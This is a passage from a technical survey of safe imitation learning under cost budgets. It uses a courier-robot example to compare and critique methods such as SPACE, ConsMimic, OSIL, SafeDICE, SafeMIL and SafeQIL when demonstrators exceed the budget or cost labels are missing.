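The objective does not distinguish between behaviours that are absent from the recordings. The best discriminator outputs D = 1 for all of them, so the reward −log D is zero whether the robot drives tidily around the yard, circles the car park or stays in the depot. A neural-network discriminator will probably give some reward for driving on an unfamiliar road if the robot brakes and steers as the driver would, but this depends on how the network generalises. The robot also has to discover the road by trial and error. A few recordings of somebody driving around the yard would probably help more than any change of algorithm.

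The worst case is a yard with no road around it. Every delivery then costs at least 1, so a budget of 0.8 allows deliveries on at most 80% of trips. The calculation is the same as before, except that the only zero-cost behaviour is to stay in the depot. The Jensen-Shannon robot therefore stays there on 43% of trips and delivers on only 57%. This is well below the 80% limit because the robot still makes some trips through the middle, and each uses as much of the budget as two trips along the edge.

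An engineer can't tell from the multiplier and the cost alone whether the robot has found a detour or stopped working, because they settle at 0.68 and 0.8 in both cases.

Roy and colleagues saw something similar with a given reward. When they imposed all of their behavioural requirements at once, the agent met them but failed entirely at its main task. It had settled on a trivial behaviour that was hard to leave without breaking a requirement. They solved this by making success at the task one of the constraints, after which the agent met every requirement and reached its goal.

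The same addition would expose the courier's problem. If the company requires deliveries on 95% of trips and there is a road around the yard, the courier can meet both the requirement and the budget. Without such a road, delivering on 95% of trips incurs a cost of at least 0.95, which exceeds the budget. At least one multiplier then keeps rising, which reveals the conflict.

A multiplier that keeps growing can also make training fail. In another of Roy and colleagues' experiments, a constraint went unsatisfied for a long time, its multiplier grew without bound, the critic's error diverged and performance collapsed. Normalising the multipliers prevented the collapse, but it cannot make an impossible budget achievable. According to *ReLOAD* (2023), a zero budget seldom causes oscillation, because the cost term dominates and the learner ignores the task. A budget somewhat below the expert's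 cost is more likely to cause the oscillation described earlier.

*Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) trains a network that outputs a separate multiplier for each state, which can show where on the route the difficulty lies, as a single multiplier cannot. A very large value marks a state from which the agent can no longer stay safe, and a moderate one marks a state from which it can only just do so. Predicted cost alone doesn't separate these cases, because an agent may break its limit either through a poor policy or because it had no safe option left. Large multipliers just inside the yard gate would suggest that the courier robot has to make its decision earlier.

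### LGAIL's claim about a single dataset

Cheng and colleagues contrast LGAIL with methods that stay close to the expert and may fail when an application needs a different cost limit. They claim that LGAIL can learn safe policies for many limits from one dataset. A wide enough range of limits will include some below the expert's own cost, so the claim has to cover experts who exceed the budget.

The claim holds when the recordings include behaviour within the cost limit, because the earlier duality argument doesn't require the expert to be safe. But "safe" here means only that the average cost is within the limit. In the three-route example, LGAIL's ideal solution still sends the robot through the middle of the yard on a quarter of its trips.

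If a safer way to do the task exists but is missing from the demonstrations, LGAIL can stay within the budget but has almost nothing to imitate for the part of the task that matters most. If the task can't be completed within the budget, LGAIL can stay within it only by doing less of the task. Both outcomes are consistent with a guarantee that the policy is safe, because that guarantee doesn't cover usefulness.

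Cheng and colleagues' experiments use Safety Gym, where hazards are scattered around an open area. Even an expert that drives through many hazards probably steers around others, so its recordings contain plenty of safe driving. This likely makes these tasks the favourable case. The later comparison by Shao and colleagues doesn't resolve the question, since LGAIL ended above its own limit on at least one task there. An informative test would gradually remove the low-cost behaviour from an expert's recordings and report task success alongside cost.

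Geiger and Straehle say that their safety layer can also be used with unsafe demonstrators, but the same imitation problem remains. If the layer blocks the driver's usual route, the robot still doesn't learn from it how the driver would have handled another route.

### SPACE: a region around the demonstrator that can widen

A task reward makes the problem easier because it gives the learner a reason to prefer good departures from the demonstrations to bad ones. In *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constraint-mismatched Baseline Policies*, Yang, Rosca and colleagues (2021) use the demonstrator as a guide instead of the goal. Their project page gives the example of learning to drive from a former racing driver or a former school bus driver. Both can teach something, but the racing driver is too risky and the bus driver too slow for the learner's own limits.

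Their method, SPACE (Safe Policy Adaptation with Constrained Exploration), takes three steps in each round:

1. Improve the expected task reward by one trust-region step.
2. Move the resulting policy to the nearest one whose total divergence from the demonstrator's policy is at most a radius h_D.
3. Move that policy to the nearest one whose expected cost is within the budget.

The divergence in step 2 is the per-step reverse KL from earlier sections, summed over the states the learner visits. The nearest policy is the one that changes the network parameters least or, alternatively, the one with the smallest KL from the policy before the move. To make the steps fast, Yang and colleagues replace reward, cost and divergence with linear approximations around the current policy, which gives a single formula for the whole round.

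If the demonstrator is over budget and the radius is small, no policy can satisfy both step 2 and step 3. The radius starts small and never shrinks, but it grows whenever the latest policy has a higher cost or a lower reward than the one before it. A rise in cost suggests that staying close to the demonstrator is pushing the learner over the limit, and a fall in reward suggests that the region is too small for the learner to improve.

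Yang and colleagues' lemma says how much to add. With J for the learner's current cost, if the new radius is at least

old radius + constant × (J − b)²,

then the region around the demonstrator overlaps the set of policies within budget and reaches its boundary. The square comes from a known inequality. For two policies to differ in expected cost by some amount, the average KL between them must be at least a constant times the square of that amount.

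This argument seems to run in the wrong direction. It gives a lower bound on how much the radius must grow for the region to reach the budget, but the lemma requires an amount that is always enough. In the two-route example, the driver uses the yard on 80% of trips, the budget is 0.2, and the region reaches the budget at a radius of 0.83. If the radius starts at zero and the constant is 1, the first excess of 0.6 adds 0.36 to the radius, which lets the robot's cost fall to about 0.41. The next excess of 0.21 adds less than 0.05, and the additions keep shrinking, with the region never quite reaching the budget. Close to the limit, the radius needs to grow in proportion to the excess, at a rate of λ*, and the squared excess becomes too small. With a constant of 10, which Yang and colleagues used in practice, the first addition is 3.6, which is more than the 0.83 required.

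Because the cost step comes last, SPACE also pushes the policy towards the budget when the two sets don't overlap. But the printed formula calculates the cost correction as if step 2 had not moved the policy. When the demonstrator is over budget, step 2 raises the cost, so the correction is too small until the next round measures the remaining excess.

Yang and colleagues also prove that SPACE comes within ε of a point where no small permitted change improves the reward, in a number of rounds that grows as 1/ε². The proof assumes that both sets are convex, limited in size and already overlapping. They concede that the size assumption is too strong in practice. The proof guarantees more progress per round when the sets are smaller, which is why they start with a small radius.

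#### Results with over-budget demonstrators

The tests cover two simulated-robot tasks, two traffic tasks and a car-racing game. In one traffic task, the learner controls traffic lights to keep cars moving but may not leave a light red for more than seven seconds in a row. In the racing game, it may brake at most five times. Yang and colleagues report that SPACE earned 40% more reward on average than other methods, with a tenth of the constraint violations. It was the only method to satisfy the constraints on every task. On the traffic-light task, its final reward was lower than the other methods', but none of them had found a policy within the limit.

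In the most relevant experiment, the learner had demonstrators with different costs on the two robot tasks. SPACE met its budget even when the demonstrator exceeded it. The over-budget demonstrator helped the learner gain reward faster at the start, while one with almost no cost helped more later. The learner ended with less reward when the radius stayed fixed at its starting value. On a task where the robot should move in a wide circle but stay inside a narrower safe strip, the learner earned 2.3 times as much reward with a widening radius as with a fixed one.

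In the racing game, the demonstrator was a person who drove badly, with a reward of only about 5. SPACE requires the demonstrator's action probabilities in every state the learner visits, so Yang and colleagues first trained a policy from the recordings. The learner moved closer to the human's policy early in training and away from it later, which is desirable when the demonstrator is poor.

The comparison probably favors SPACE somewhat. Four of the five rival methods add an imitation term to the reward, and Yang and colleagues set its weight to 1 without tuning it for each task. Two of these four are meant to reduce the weight during training, but the printed rule raises it to a power between 0 and 1, which leaves a weight of 1 unchanged. The published learning curves for fixed and fading weights differ, so the code presumably differed from the printed description.

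SPACE also doesn't keep the learner within budget throughout training. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that it still tries out policies that violate the constraint.

The main obstacle for the courier company is that SPACE needs a task reward. Without one, SPACE loses its first step and one of its two reasons for widening the region. The company could score punctual deliveries, but it relies on the recordings for much of what it wants from the driver, such as smooth braking and tidy parking, because nobody has written a formula for it. As the region's radius grows, those habits influence the robot less. SPACE optimizes for reward within the budget, so its policy may be far from the closest feasible copy of the driver.

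### ConsMimic: imitating as far as the task allows

Wen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Style Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations under Task Optimality*, keep imitation as the objective and put the task in the constraint. Their method, ConsMimic, is meant for robots that should move in a natural way but have only ill-fitting demonstrations, such as human motion recorded on flat ground for a humanoid that has to climb stairs. It solves

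maximise the imitation reward, subject to V(π) ≥ α V*,

where V(π) is the policy's expected task reward, V* is the best achievable value and α is a fraction between 0 and 1 that the user chooses. With α = 0.9, the robot may give up a tenth of its task performance to look more like the demonstrations.

A multiplier λ rises when task performance falls below the threshold and drops when it is above. Wen and colleagues combine the two advantages as

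σ(λ) × task advantage + (1 − σ(λ)) × imitation advantage,

after rescaling both. The sigmoid function σ squeezes λ into a weight between 0 and 1, so even a runaway multiplier can't produce huge updates. They accept a less exact solution in return for this stability.

V* is unknown in advance, so ConsMimic first trains the robot on the task alone and uses the average value it reaches as the initial estimate. During imitation, it raises the estimate whenever the robot does better. This keeps the threshold at a fraction of a value that a policy has already achieved, which avoids the impossible constraints described above. But the estimate is the highest of many noisy averages, so it tends to be slightly too high, and at α = 1 the robot would almost always appear to fall short. On a task where a robot arm had to reach a target and the demonstrations followed a wavy path, the arm did ignore the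 demonstrations at α = 1, but it picked up some of their shape at 0.9 and followed them fully at 0.8.

Wen and colleagues tested ConsMimic on six tasks with an arm, a four-legged robot and a humanoid, using five seeds each. Its task performance was close to that of a robot trained on the task alone, and it imitated better than every alternative that could do the task. A fixed imitation weight of 0.5 gave the closest imitation but failed on stairs and stepping stones. On the real four-legged robot, ConsMimic reduced mechanical work per run from 1,337 to 1,143 joules and gave a springier trot. The spread between runs was about 500 joules, so the energy saving is less certain than the change in gait.

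The courier company could use the same scheme with a delivery score as the task. The robot would then copy the driver's manner wherever this doesn't hurt deliveries, and the company could add the yard budget as a second constraint. Using cost itself as the task would need care because V* would be negative. If the lowest achievable cost is 10, then V* is −10 and 0.9 × V* is −9, which no policy can reach.

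The preliminary training phase is useful on its own. The company could train a robot to make deliveries at the lowest possible cost, without imitating the driver. If that robot exceeds the budget, one that must also imitate the driver probably will too.

Wen and colleagues acknowledge that ConsMimic can't distinguish the parts of a demonstration worth copying from the rest. When performance drops, it reduces the weight on the whole imitation reward. If shortcuts through the yard cause the drop, the robot may also lose some of the driver's smooth braking. A cost function defined on the yard is more selective because it penalises only the behaviour the company objects to.

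### A careless expert or a wrong budget

When an expert exceeds the budget, none of these methods can determine whether the expert or the budget is wrong. The driver may be careless and habitually take risks to save a few minutes. Or the budget may be wrong, perhaps because deliveries are impossible without crossing the yard, or because the cost function counts a second in an empty yard the same as a second among moving forklifts.

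Many published methods assume the expert can be trusted, including those of Shao and colleagues and of Papadopoulos and Vouros. Cao and colleagues observe that many safe imitation methods assume safe or reliable demonstrations and then concentrate on the most safety-critical states. If the demonstrator were a careless driver, the robot would learn the driver's unsafe behavior most thoroughly on the dangerous part of the route.

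If the driver is careless, the company should enforce its own budget, record some safer trips and put a separate limit on the worst behaviour. If the budget is wrong, the company should raise it or improve the cost function, and a method such as CCIL becomes reasonable. The multiplier λ measures how strongly the recordings conflict with the budget. A reckless driver and a highly skilled one with identical recordings produce the same λ, so it doesn't help the company decide which case applies.

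If most drivers stay within budget on the same deliveries, the recorded driver is probably the problem. If none of them does, the budget may be wrong. *DIAL* (2025) takes a related approach, learning a distribution of constraints from demonstrations of several tasks and then adjusting the level of risk for a new one, partly to correct for individual experts' biases. The driver's own trips can also help, because if those within budget arrived on time, the yard wasn't necessary.

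Even if the driver was right to exceed the budget, that budget may still be correct for the robot. A driver can make eye contact with a forklift operator and agree on who goes first. The same ten seconds in the yard may be more dangerous for a robot that can't do this.

The right target cost also depends on the purpose of the imitation. Geiger and Straehle note that a safety constraint can make simulated traffic unrealistic if real drivers are unsafe, although imitation without constraints can produce unrealistically many collisions. A company simulating its drivers should aim for their actual cost, but one deploying a robot in the yard has no reason to reproduce their accidents.

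When the evidence is unclear, it seems better to enforce the budget first. If the budget is too strict, the company will notice late or missing deliveries within days and can raise the limit. If the company instead trusts recordings of a careless driver, it may not discover the mistake until the robot hits somebody.

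## Learning when costs are unlabelled or the data are fixed

Most of the methods described so far have the robot drive during training and record a cost at every step. The courier company may be unable to do either. A half-trained robot may be too dangerous to run near forklifts, which leaves the driver's recordings as the only data. The company may also have no written cost function, even though any supervisor could pick out the trips that were too risky.

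### Estimating cost without running the policy

Lagrangian training raises or lowers the multiplier λ according to the learner's measured cost. When the data are fixed, the learner cannot run its policy to measure this cost, so it has to estimate it from trajectories that other policies generated.

The robot could reweight the driver's trips by how much more likely each one is under its own policy than under the driver's. But if the robot is just 5% more likely than the driver to take each action in a 100-step trip, that trip gets a weight of about 130, and a few such trips can dominate the estimate.

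The more common tool is a cost critic, which estimates the cost of whatever the robot would do next. If that action isn't in the recordings, the critic has to extrapolate, and training pushes the policy towards the actions with the lowest estimates. Suppose ten unfamiliar actions each have a true cost of 1, and the critic's errors are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.5. The lowest of the ten estimates is about 0.23 on average, so the policy favours an action that appears to have about a quarter of its true cost. Driving would soon expose the error, but the robot can't drive while it learns from fixed data.

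Offline learning from rewards has the same problem. Papadopoulos and Vouros describe several methods that deal with it by making value estimates pessimistic for actions outside the data. For a cost critic, pessimism means raising the estimate.

Errors in the critic's cost estimate carry over to the constraint. If the budget is 4 and the critic predicts a cost of 4 when the true cost is 6, λ stops rising even though the robot is over budget, and the recordings contain no evidence of the violation. When costs are also unlabelled, the critic must sum step costs predicted by another learned model.

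### OSIL: learning a cost from trips marked as too risky

*OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) addresses both problems together. Its method needs two sets of trajectories that do the task well: a large "union" set, whose costs vary widely, and a small "non-preferred" set, whose costs are high. For the courier company, these could be all of the driver's trips and 50 that a supervisor marked as too risky. Neither set has step-by-step cost or reward labels.

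OSIL first trains a cost model c̃(s,a), a network with outputs between 0 and 1. It takes a short segment τ_N from a marked trip and another, τ_U, from the union set, adds up the discounted model costs of each to get C(τ), and maximises the probability

exp(C(τ_N)) / ( exp(C(τ_N)) + exp(C(τ_U)) ).

This is the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to infer scores from comparisons. Training always treats the marked segment as having the higher cost. This is right on average but sometimes wrong, because the union set also contains risky trips and a marked trip has harmless stretches. A second loss gives steps from the same segment similar internal representations. Segments are five steps long by default.

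Next, a cost critic Q learns from the union set to predict the discounted total of c̃ under the current policy.

The reward is also unknown, so Burnwal and colleagues replace it with closeness to the data. If π_U is the policy behind the union set and J is expected total reward, they prove that

J(π) ≥ J(π_U) − (2ε / (1 − γ)) × √( largest KL(π_U to π) in any state ),

where ε is the most that a single action can change the learner's expected future reward. A policy close to π_U therefore earns nearly as much as π_U. The guarantee is loose: with γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, a divergence of 0.01 still allows a loss of 20, when rewards of up to 1 per step can total at most 100. To get a practical objective, they replace the largest divergence with the average over recorded states. The problem then becomes behavioural cloning subject to E[Q(s₀, π(s₀))] ≤ b, where s₀ is the starting state. They acknowledge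 that the learner may choose badly in states that the recordings barely cover.

Finally, OSIL relaxes the constraint and minimises

average of −log π(a|s) + average of α Q(s₀, π(s₀)),

with the adaptive penalty

α = ᾱ / average of exp( Q(s₀,a₀) − Q(s₀, π(s₀)) ).

Here a₀ is the recorded action, and the user sets ᾱ. α is 2.7 times ᾱ if the critic predicts a cost 1 higher for the robot's action than for the driver's, and 0.37 times ᾱ if it predicts a cost 1 lower.

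Neither this loss nor the formula for α includes the budget b. OSIL compares the robot with the recordings rather than with a limit, so the penalty weakens once the robot's actions look safer than the driver's, even if both are far over the company's budget. Both terms in the exponent also assume that the robot's own policy takes over after the first action. If s₀ were the start of a trip, the comparison would cover only the robot's first move out of the depot, so the code probably draws states from throughout the recordings.

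#### Tests of OSIL

Burnwal and colleagues used three tasks with speed limits and three navigation tasks from the offline benchmark discussed in the previous section, after removing all costs and rewards. For each task, they marked 50 trajectories drawn at random from the highest-cost 30% of those with good rewards. The difference in average cost between the marked trajectories and the union set varied a lot by task. On Walker2d the averages were 616 and 125, but on Swimmer they were 155 and 110.

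OSIL's costs were comparable to those of an offline learner that had the true costs and rewards, and its rewards stayed competitive. Burnwal and colleagues report that its cost result, averaged over the six tasks, was nearly 2.8 times better than the best rival's. Their cost scale sets the fully informed learner's cost to zero, so this ratio compares costs above that learner's, not total costs.

Results depend heavily on the number and quality of the marked trajectories. On the navigation task PointCircle2, results worsened as Burnwal and colleagues cut the number of marked trajectories from 50 to 5, and as they replaced more of them with ordinary ones, although OSIL still beat the other methods when 20% of the marks were wrong. When the marked set included trajectories that did the task badly, no method learned a safe policy on either of the two tasks tested. A few examples can't cover the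 many ways to do a task badly, so a supervisor should mark the risky trajectories and leave out those that were only slow.

### SafeDICE: subtracting the bad behaviour

Jang, Kim and colleagues, in *SafeDICE* (2023), start from the same two kinds of data but never learn a cost. They assume that the unlabelled data mix two policies, a low-cost one and the high-cost one that also produced the marked trajectories. Writing d for an occupancy measure scaled to sum to 1, and f for the unknown share of high-cost behaviour,

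d_unlabelled = (1 − f) d_low + f d_high.

So d_low equals (d_unlabelled − f d_high) / (1 − f). SafeDICE sets f to the smallest value of d_unlabelled / d_high over all state-action pairs, which is the largest f that keeps d_low from going negative anywhere. It estimates this ratio with a discriminator. It then searches for the valid occupancy measure closest to d_low in reverse KL, and trains a policy by behavioural cloning on the recordings, weighted to match that measure.

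Jang and colleagues prove that the estimate of d_low is nearly exact if the high-cost policy often does something that the low-cost policy almost never does. The proof also assumes that the marked trajectories are representative. Suppose that the earlier three-route driver (10% of trips around the yard, 30% along its edge, 60% through the middle) should only have gone around. If a third of the marked trips were along the edge and two thirds through the middle, as in the driver's other risky trips, then f = 0.9 and only the trips around the yard remain. But if the supervisor happens to mark 40% edge trips and 60% middle trips, f falls to 0.75. The robot then never takes the edge but drives through the middle on 60% of trips, as often as the driver did.

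The damage isn't always this bad. In a small grid world where the labelled and unlabelled bad behaviour came in different proportions, Jang and colleagues found that SafeDICE still avoided all of it.

Trips of intermediate cost cause a related problem because they belong to neither policy. If the supervisor marks only middle trips, SafeDICE removes those and keeps every edge trip. The robot's average cost is then 0.75 whether the company's budget is 0.8 or 0.1, just as it is when someone discards the middle trips by hand.

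The table compares SafeDICE with cloning all the unlabelled data. The last column gives the average cost of the low-cost recordings that SafeDICE was supposed to recover.

| Task | Cloning: cost, violating episodes | SafeDICE: cost, violating episodes | Low-cost recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 184, 48% | 155, 34% | 72 |
| Walker | 152, 22% | 69, 0% | 56 |
| Quadruped | 178, 38% | 148, 24% | 97 |
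| Goal | 51, 38% | 39, 21% | 14 |
| Button | 98, 49% | 71, 30% | 12 |

SafeDICE lowered the cost on every task but came close to the low-cost recordings only on Walker. On Cartpole, the average cost of its worst tenth of episodes was slightly higher than with cloning (404 against 393). Jang and colleagues attribute this to starting positions from which a violation is unavoidable. But COptiDICE, an offline method that is given the true costs, averaged only 184 in its worst tenth and violated the limit in 6% of episodes, so most of SafeDICE's cost in its worst episodes must have been avoidable.

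### SafeMIL: comparing bags of trajectories

A single comparison between a marked and an unmarked trajectory can easily be wrong, so *SafeMIL* compares bags of 128 trajectories, or of short segments from them. One bag comes from the marked set and the other from the unlabelled set, and the cost model learns to give the marked bag the higher average cost, again through the Bradley-Terry formula. This is a form of multiple instance learning, in which the learner has a label for each bag but not for the individual items in it.

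The theory depends on the chance that an unlabelled bag contains at least one low-cost trajectory. If 10% of the unlabelled trajectories are low-cost, that chance is 10% for a bag of one trajectory and almost 100% for a bag of 128. One low-cost trajectory guarantees a lower average only if all the high-cost ones cost about the same, as the proof assumes. In practice, large bags probably help mainly because average costs vary less than the costs of single trajectories. Larger bags lowered the cost on Swimmer, but on PointGoal1, bags of 1 and 8 did slightly better than large ones.

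The published algorithm learns a policy by cloning all trajectories, weighting each by exp(−Ĉ/β), where Ĉ is its learned cost and β = 0.5. This is the exponential reweighting from earlier sections, with 1/β in place of λ and a learned cost in place of a known one. One could instead clone only the trajectories whose Ĉ is below a threshold b̂.

The next table gives each method's average cost per episode minus COptiDICE's. T-REX-WBC learns a reward by ranking unlabelled trajectories above marked ones, then uses that reward to weight behaviour cloning.

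| Task | Cloning | T-REX-WBC | SafeDICE | SafeMIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 14.7 | 9.3 | 6.9 | 1.2 |
| Swimmer | 89.8 | 60.4 | 142.6 | 10.2 |
| Ant | 38.5 | 25.7 | 41.0 | 0.9 |
| PointCircle2 | 83.4 | 4.8 | 65.4 | 39.2 |
| PointGoal1 | 10.3 | 11.0 | 11.1 | 5.6 |
| PointButton1 | −10.7 | −15.1 | −11.1 | −10.3 |

SafeMIL works very well on speed-limit tasks but much less well on navigation tasks. On PointCircle2, its excess cost is eight times that of T-REX-WBC. On PointButton1, even plain cloning has a lower cost than COptiDICE, so a cost below COptiDICE's there isn't evidence of safety.

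Burnwal and colleagues blame SafeDICE's weak results in their tests on its assumption that trajectories are either low-cost or high-cost. That can't be the whole explanation, because SafeDICE also did no better than cloning on Swimmer, Ant and PointGoal1 in *SafeMIL*, where the unlabelled data fit the assumption by including only trajectories from the lowest-cost and highest-cost quarters. Both papers set SafeDICE's gradient penalty, which smooths the discriminator, to 10, whereas Jang and colleagues used 0.1. *SafeMIL* also used 200 unlabelled trajectories instead of thousands. Either change could have hurt a method that depends on the minimum of an estimated ratio. Neither paper compares OSIL with SafeMIL, although the same three researchers developed both.

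### A learned cost has no fixed unit

A company can set a budget of four seconds in the yard, two litres of fuel or one collision per thousand trips. It can't apply any of these budgets to a cost learned from ranked trajectories, because the rankings don't determine the cost's unit.

Comparisons between segments of equal length don't determine the zero point of the learned cost. Adding 0.1 to the cost of every step leaves all these comparisons unchanged, but with γ = 0.99 it adds about 10 to the discounted cost of a long trip, enough to put a perfectly safe robot over a budget of 4. The scale depends on how consistent the comparisons are, how long the segments are and settings such as weight decay, so it doesn't correspond to units such as seconds or collisions.

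In the three-route example, if the learned cost equals the true cost, SafeMIL's weights with β = 0.5 produce a policy with an average cost of 0.41, well within the budget of 0.8. If a slightly different training run halves all the learned costs, the ranking stays the same, but the same β gives an average cost of 0.94, which is over budget.

None of the three methods lets a company set a budget in real units. In OSIL, ᾱ controls caution, and Burnwal and colleagues set it to 0.01 for the speed-limit tasks and 0.005 for navigation. SafeDICE trains without a threshold and relies on the estimated share f. *SafeMIL* defines b̂ in learned units but uses β instead. These settings are in effect the fixed penalty weights that a budget was supposed to replace. The company's standard enters only through the supervisor's choice of which trips to mark, and Burnwal and colleagues warn that this choice can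 carry human biases into the policy.

A learned cost also differs from harm because the model scores how typical a step is of marked trips. If most of the marked trips took place in the rain, the model may penalize the robot for wet ground. It may also give a collision and a near miss the same score, since its output cannot exceed 1.

The company could give the learned cost a unit by measuring the real cost of a sample of trips, say with a stopwatch, and plotting the two against each other. Burnwal and colleagues compared their learned costs with the benchmark's true costs in this way. Their model recovered the total cost of trajectories on three of the six tasks and partly recovered it on Swimmer, PointGoal1 and PointButton1. Where the two costs are closely related, the company can convert a budget in seconds into one in learned cost. But the conversion holds only for trips like those in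 the sample, and the robot may find actions whose cost the model underestimates.

Alternatively, the company could pick some trips it considers acceptable and require the robot's learned cost to be no higher than theirs. The unit then cancels out, as does the unknown zero point if the trips are equally long. This replaces the stated budget with a relative one, much as CCIL does.

### Safe demonstrations as the only evidence

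Sometimes the company has no marked trips, only recordings of a driver it trusts. SCOPIL, from Papadopoulos and Vouros, covers the case in which the learner can act and observe a task reward but never sees a cost. It maximises reward plus entropy subject to

KL(expert to learner) ≤ δ,

and adjusts a multiplier on the divergence by dual gradient steps. The idea is that a policy close enough to a safe expert's must be nearly as safe.

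How closely the learner must match the expert depends on costs that the learner doesn't know. If the expert always goes around the yard, δ = 0.05 lets the robot enter it on 4.9% of trips. If each of those trips has a cost of ten seconds, the average over all trips is about half a second. If each ends in a collision with a cost of 2,000, the average is 98. Papadopoulos and Vouros acknowledge that small departures from the expert may have very high costs. They suggest δ = 0 for hard constraints, but only an exact copy of the expert satisfies that, so the reward would have no effect. Their list of settings doesn't include the δ they used.

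A test of SCOPIL used a simulated marble maze, in which the learner tilts a board to roll a ball into a hole without crossing a line or a circle. With 40 demonstrated games, SCOPIL averaged 0.09 violations per game, compared with 1.54 for an inverse constrained learning method and 1.99 for a learner that ignored the constraints. With nine constraints instead of two, SCOPIL's average rose to 1.71.

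Removing the entropy bonus from the constraint term made the imitation closer and cut violations to 0.035 per game when the ball started from demonstrated positions. From new positions, the ball stayed within the limits but no longer reached the hole.

#### SafeQIL

SafeQIL, a later method from Papadopoulos and Vouros, builds safety into the Q-values, the learner's estimates of future reward for each action. A discriminator φ(s) estimates the probability that a state comes from the demonstrations. Where φ is high, the learner mostly updates Q with the task reward. Where φ is low, it mostly uses the penalty log φ(s), which is about −0.1 at φ = 0.9 and −4.6 at φ = 0.01. A further loss term discourages the value of an action in an unfamiliar state from exceeding a target computed from the closest demonstrated state. (The published formula picks the state with the lowest cosine similarity, which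 would be the least similar one, so it presumably means distance.)

Judging each step separately lets the method credit the robot for returning to safety. Some earlier methods judge a whole trajectory by multiplying the φ values of its steps. A hundred steps each rated 95% safe then have a product of 0.006, and one unusual step can make an otherwise safe trajectory look unsafe.

Papadopoulos and Vouros recorded 40 zero-cost human demonstrations for each of four tasks. In the table, VICRL is an inverse constrained learning method that infers a probability distribution over constraints, and SAC-GAIL is adversarial imitation without a cost term.

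| Task | Human: reward, cost | SafeQIL | VICRL | SAC-GAIL | No constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 11.4, 0 | 5.3, 34 | 21.9, 63 | 7.2, 45 | 27.5, 49 |
| PointCircle2 | 24.3, 0 | 27.1, 29 | 26.3, 5 | 11.9, 34 | 58.8, 392 |
| CarButton1 | 14.1, 0 | −3.8, 70 | −14.1, 35 | 0.1, 98 | 19.5, 299 |
| CarPush2 | 7.5, 0 | −0.6, 57 | −9.1, 56 | 0.8, 88 | 1.5, 245 |

SafeQIL cut the cost by 30% to 93% compared with the unconstrained learner. But its average cost never fell below 29, above the usual benchmark limit of 25, even though every demonstration had a cost of zero. On the two car tasks its reward was also negative, so it was neither safe nor useful there. The results come from only three seeds, and the spread on CarButton1 (73) was as large as the average cost.

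The evidence for the limit on Q-values is also weak. Removing the limit slightly lowered the average cost on PointGoal1, from 34 to 29, but made it vary much more between seeds. Zero-cost demonstrations show where careful people go but never show a hazard being hit, so the learner has to treat anything unfamiliar as potentially unsafe, even an empty stretch of road.

### Inferring the constraint from the expert

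Inverse constrained learning estimates the constraint itself. With the reward known, it alternates between training the best policy under the current constraint and raising the cost of anything that policy does but the expert doesn't. For example, if cutting through a yard is quicker but the expert goes around it, the method raises the cost of entering the yard.

Many constraints can explain the same behaviour. An expert who never enters the yard may be avoiding forklifts or wet concrete. Researchers therefore usually look for the smallest set of constraints that accounts for the demonstrations. A hard constraint allows no violations, so a single recorded trip through the yard shows that the yard is allowed. A soft constraint tolerates some violations, for example by limiting their expected cost, so how often the expert enters the yard is evidence about the limit.

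Demonstrations of several tasks narrow down the possible constraints, provided the same constraint applies to all the tasks. A driver who goes around the yard on the way to ten different addresses is probably avoiding the yard, not just preferring a particular road. Papadopoulos and Vouros describe CoCoRL, which doesn't need rewards and learns a convex set of safe behaviour that carries over to new tasks. A convex set is a natural choice because if every demonstrator stays within the limit, any mixture of their occupancy measures does too.

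That argument fails if one of the demonstrators exceeds the limit. Most inverse constrained learning methods also assume that the expert satisfies the constraints, and they assign high cost to other policies, so they treat whatever the expert does regularly as permitted. If such a method learns from the courier's original driver, it will infer a limit of at least eight seconds in the yard per trip, twice the company's budget.

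The inferred penalty is too small as well. Suppose using the yard saves time worth a reward of 2, and the driver chooses each route with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward minus its penalty. Taking the yard on 80% of trips then implies a penalty of 0.61, but the penalty would have to be 2.41 for the robot to take it on only 40%. If the driver took the yard every time, the method would find no constraint.

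Marking trips avoids part of this problem, because a supervisor can apply a stricter standard than the driver did. But the trips left unmarked may still be unacceptable. If every recorded trip exceeds the cost budget, the robot will still exceed it after the worst trips are removed.
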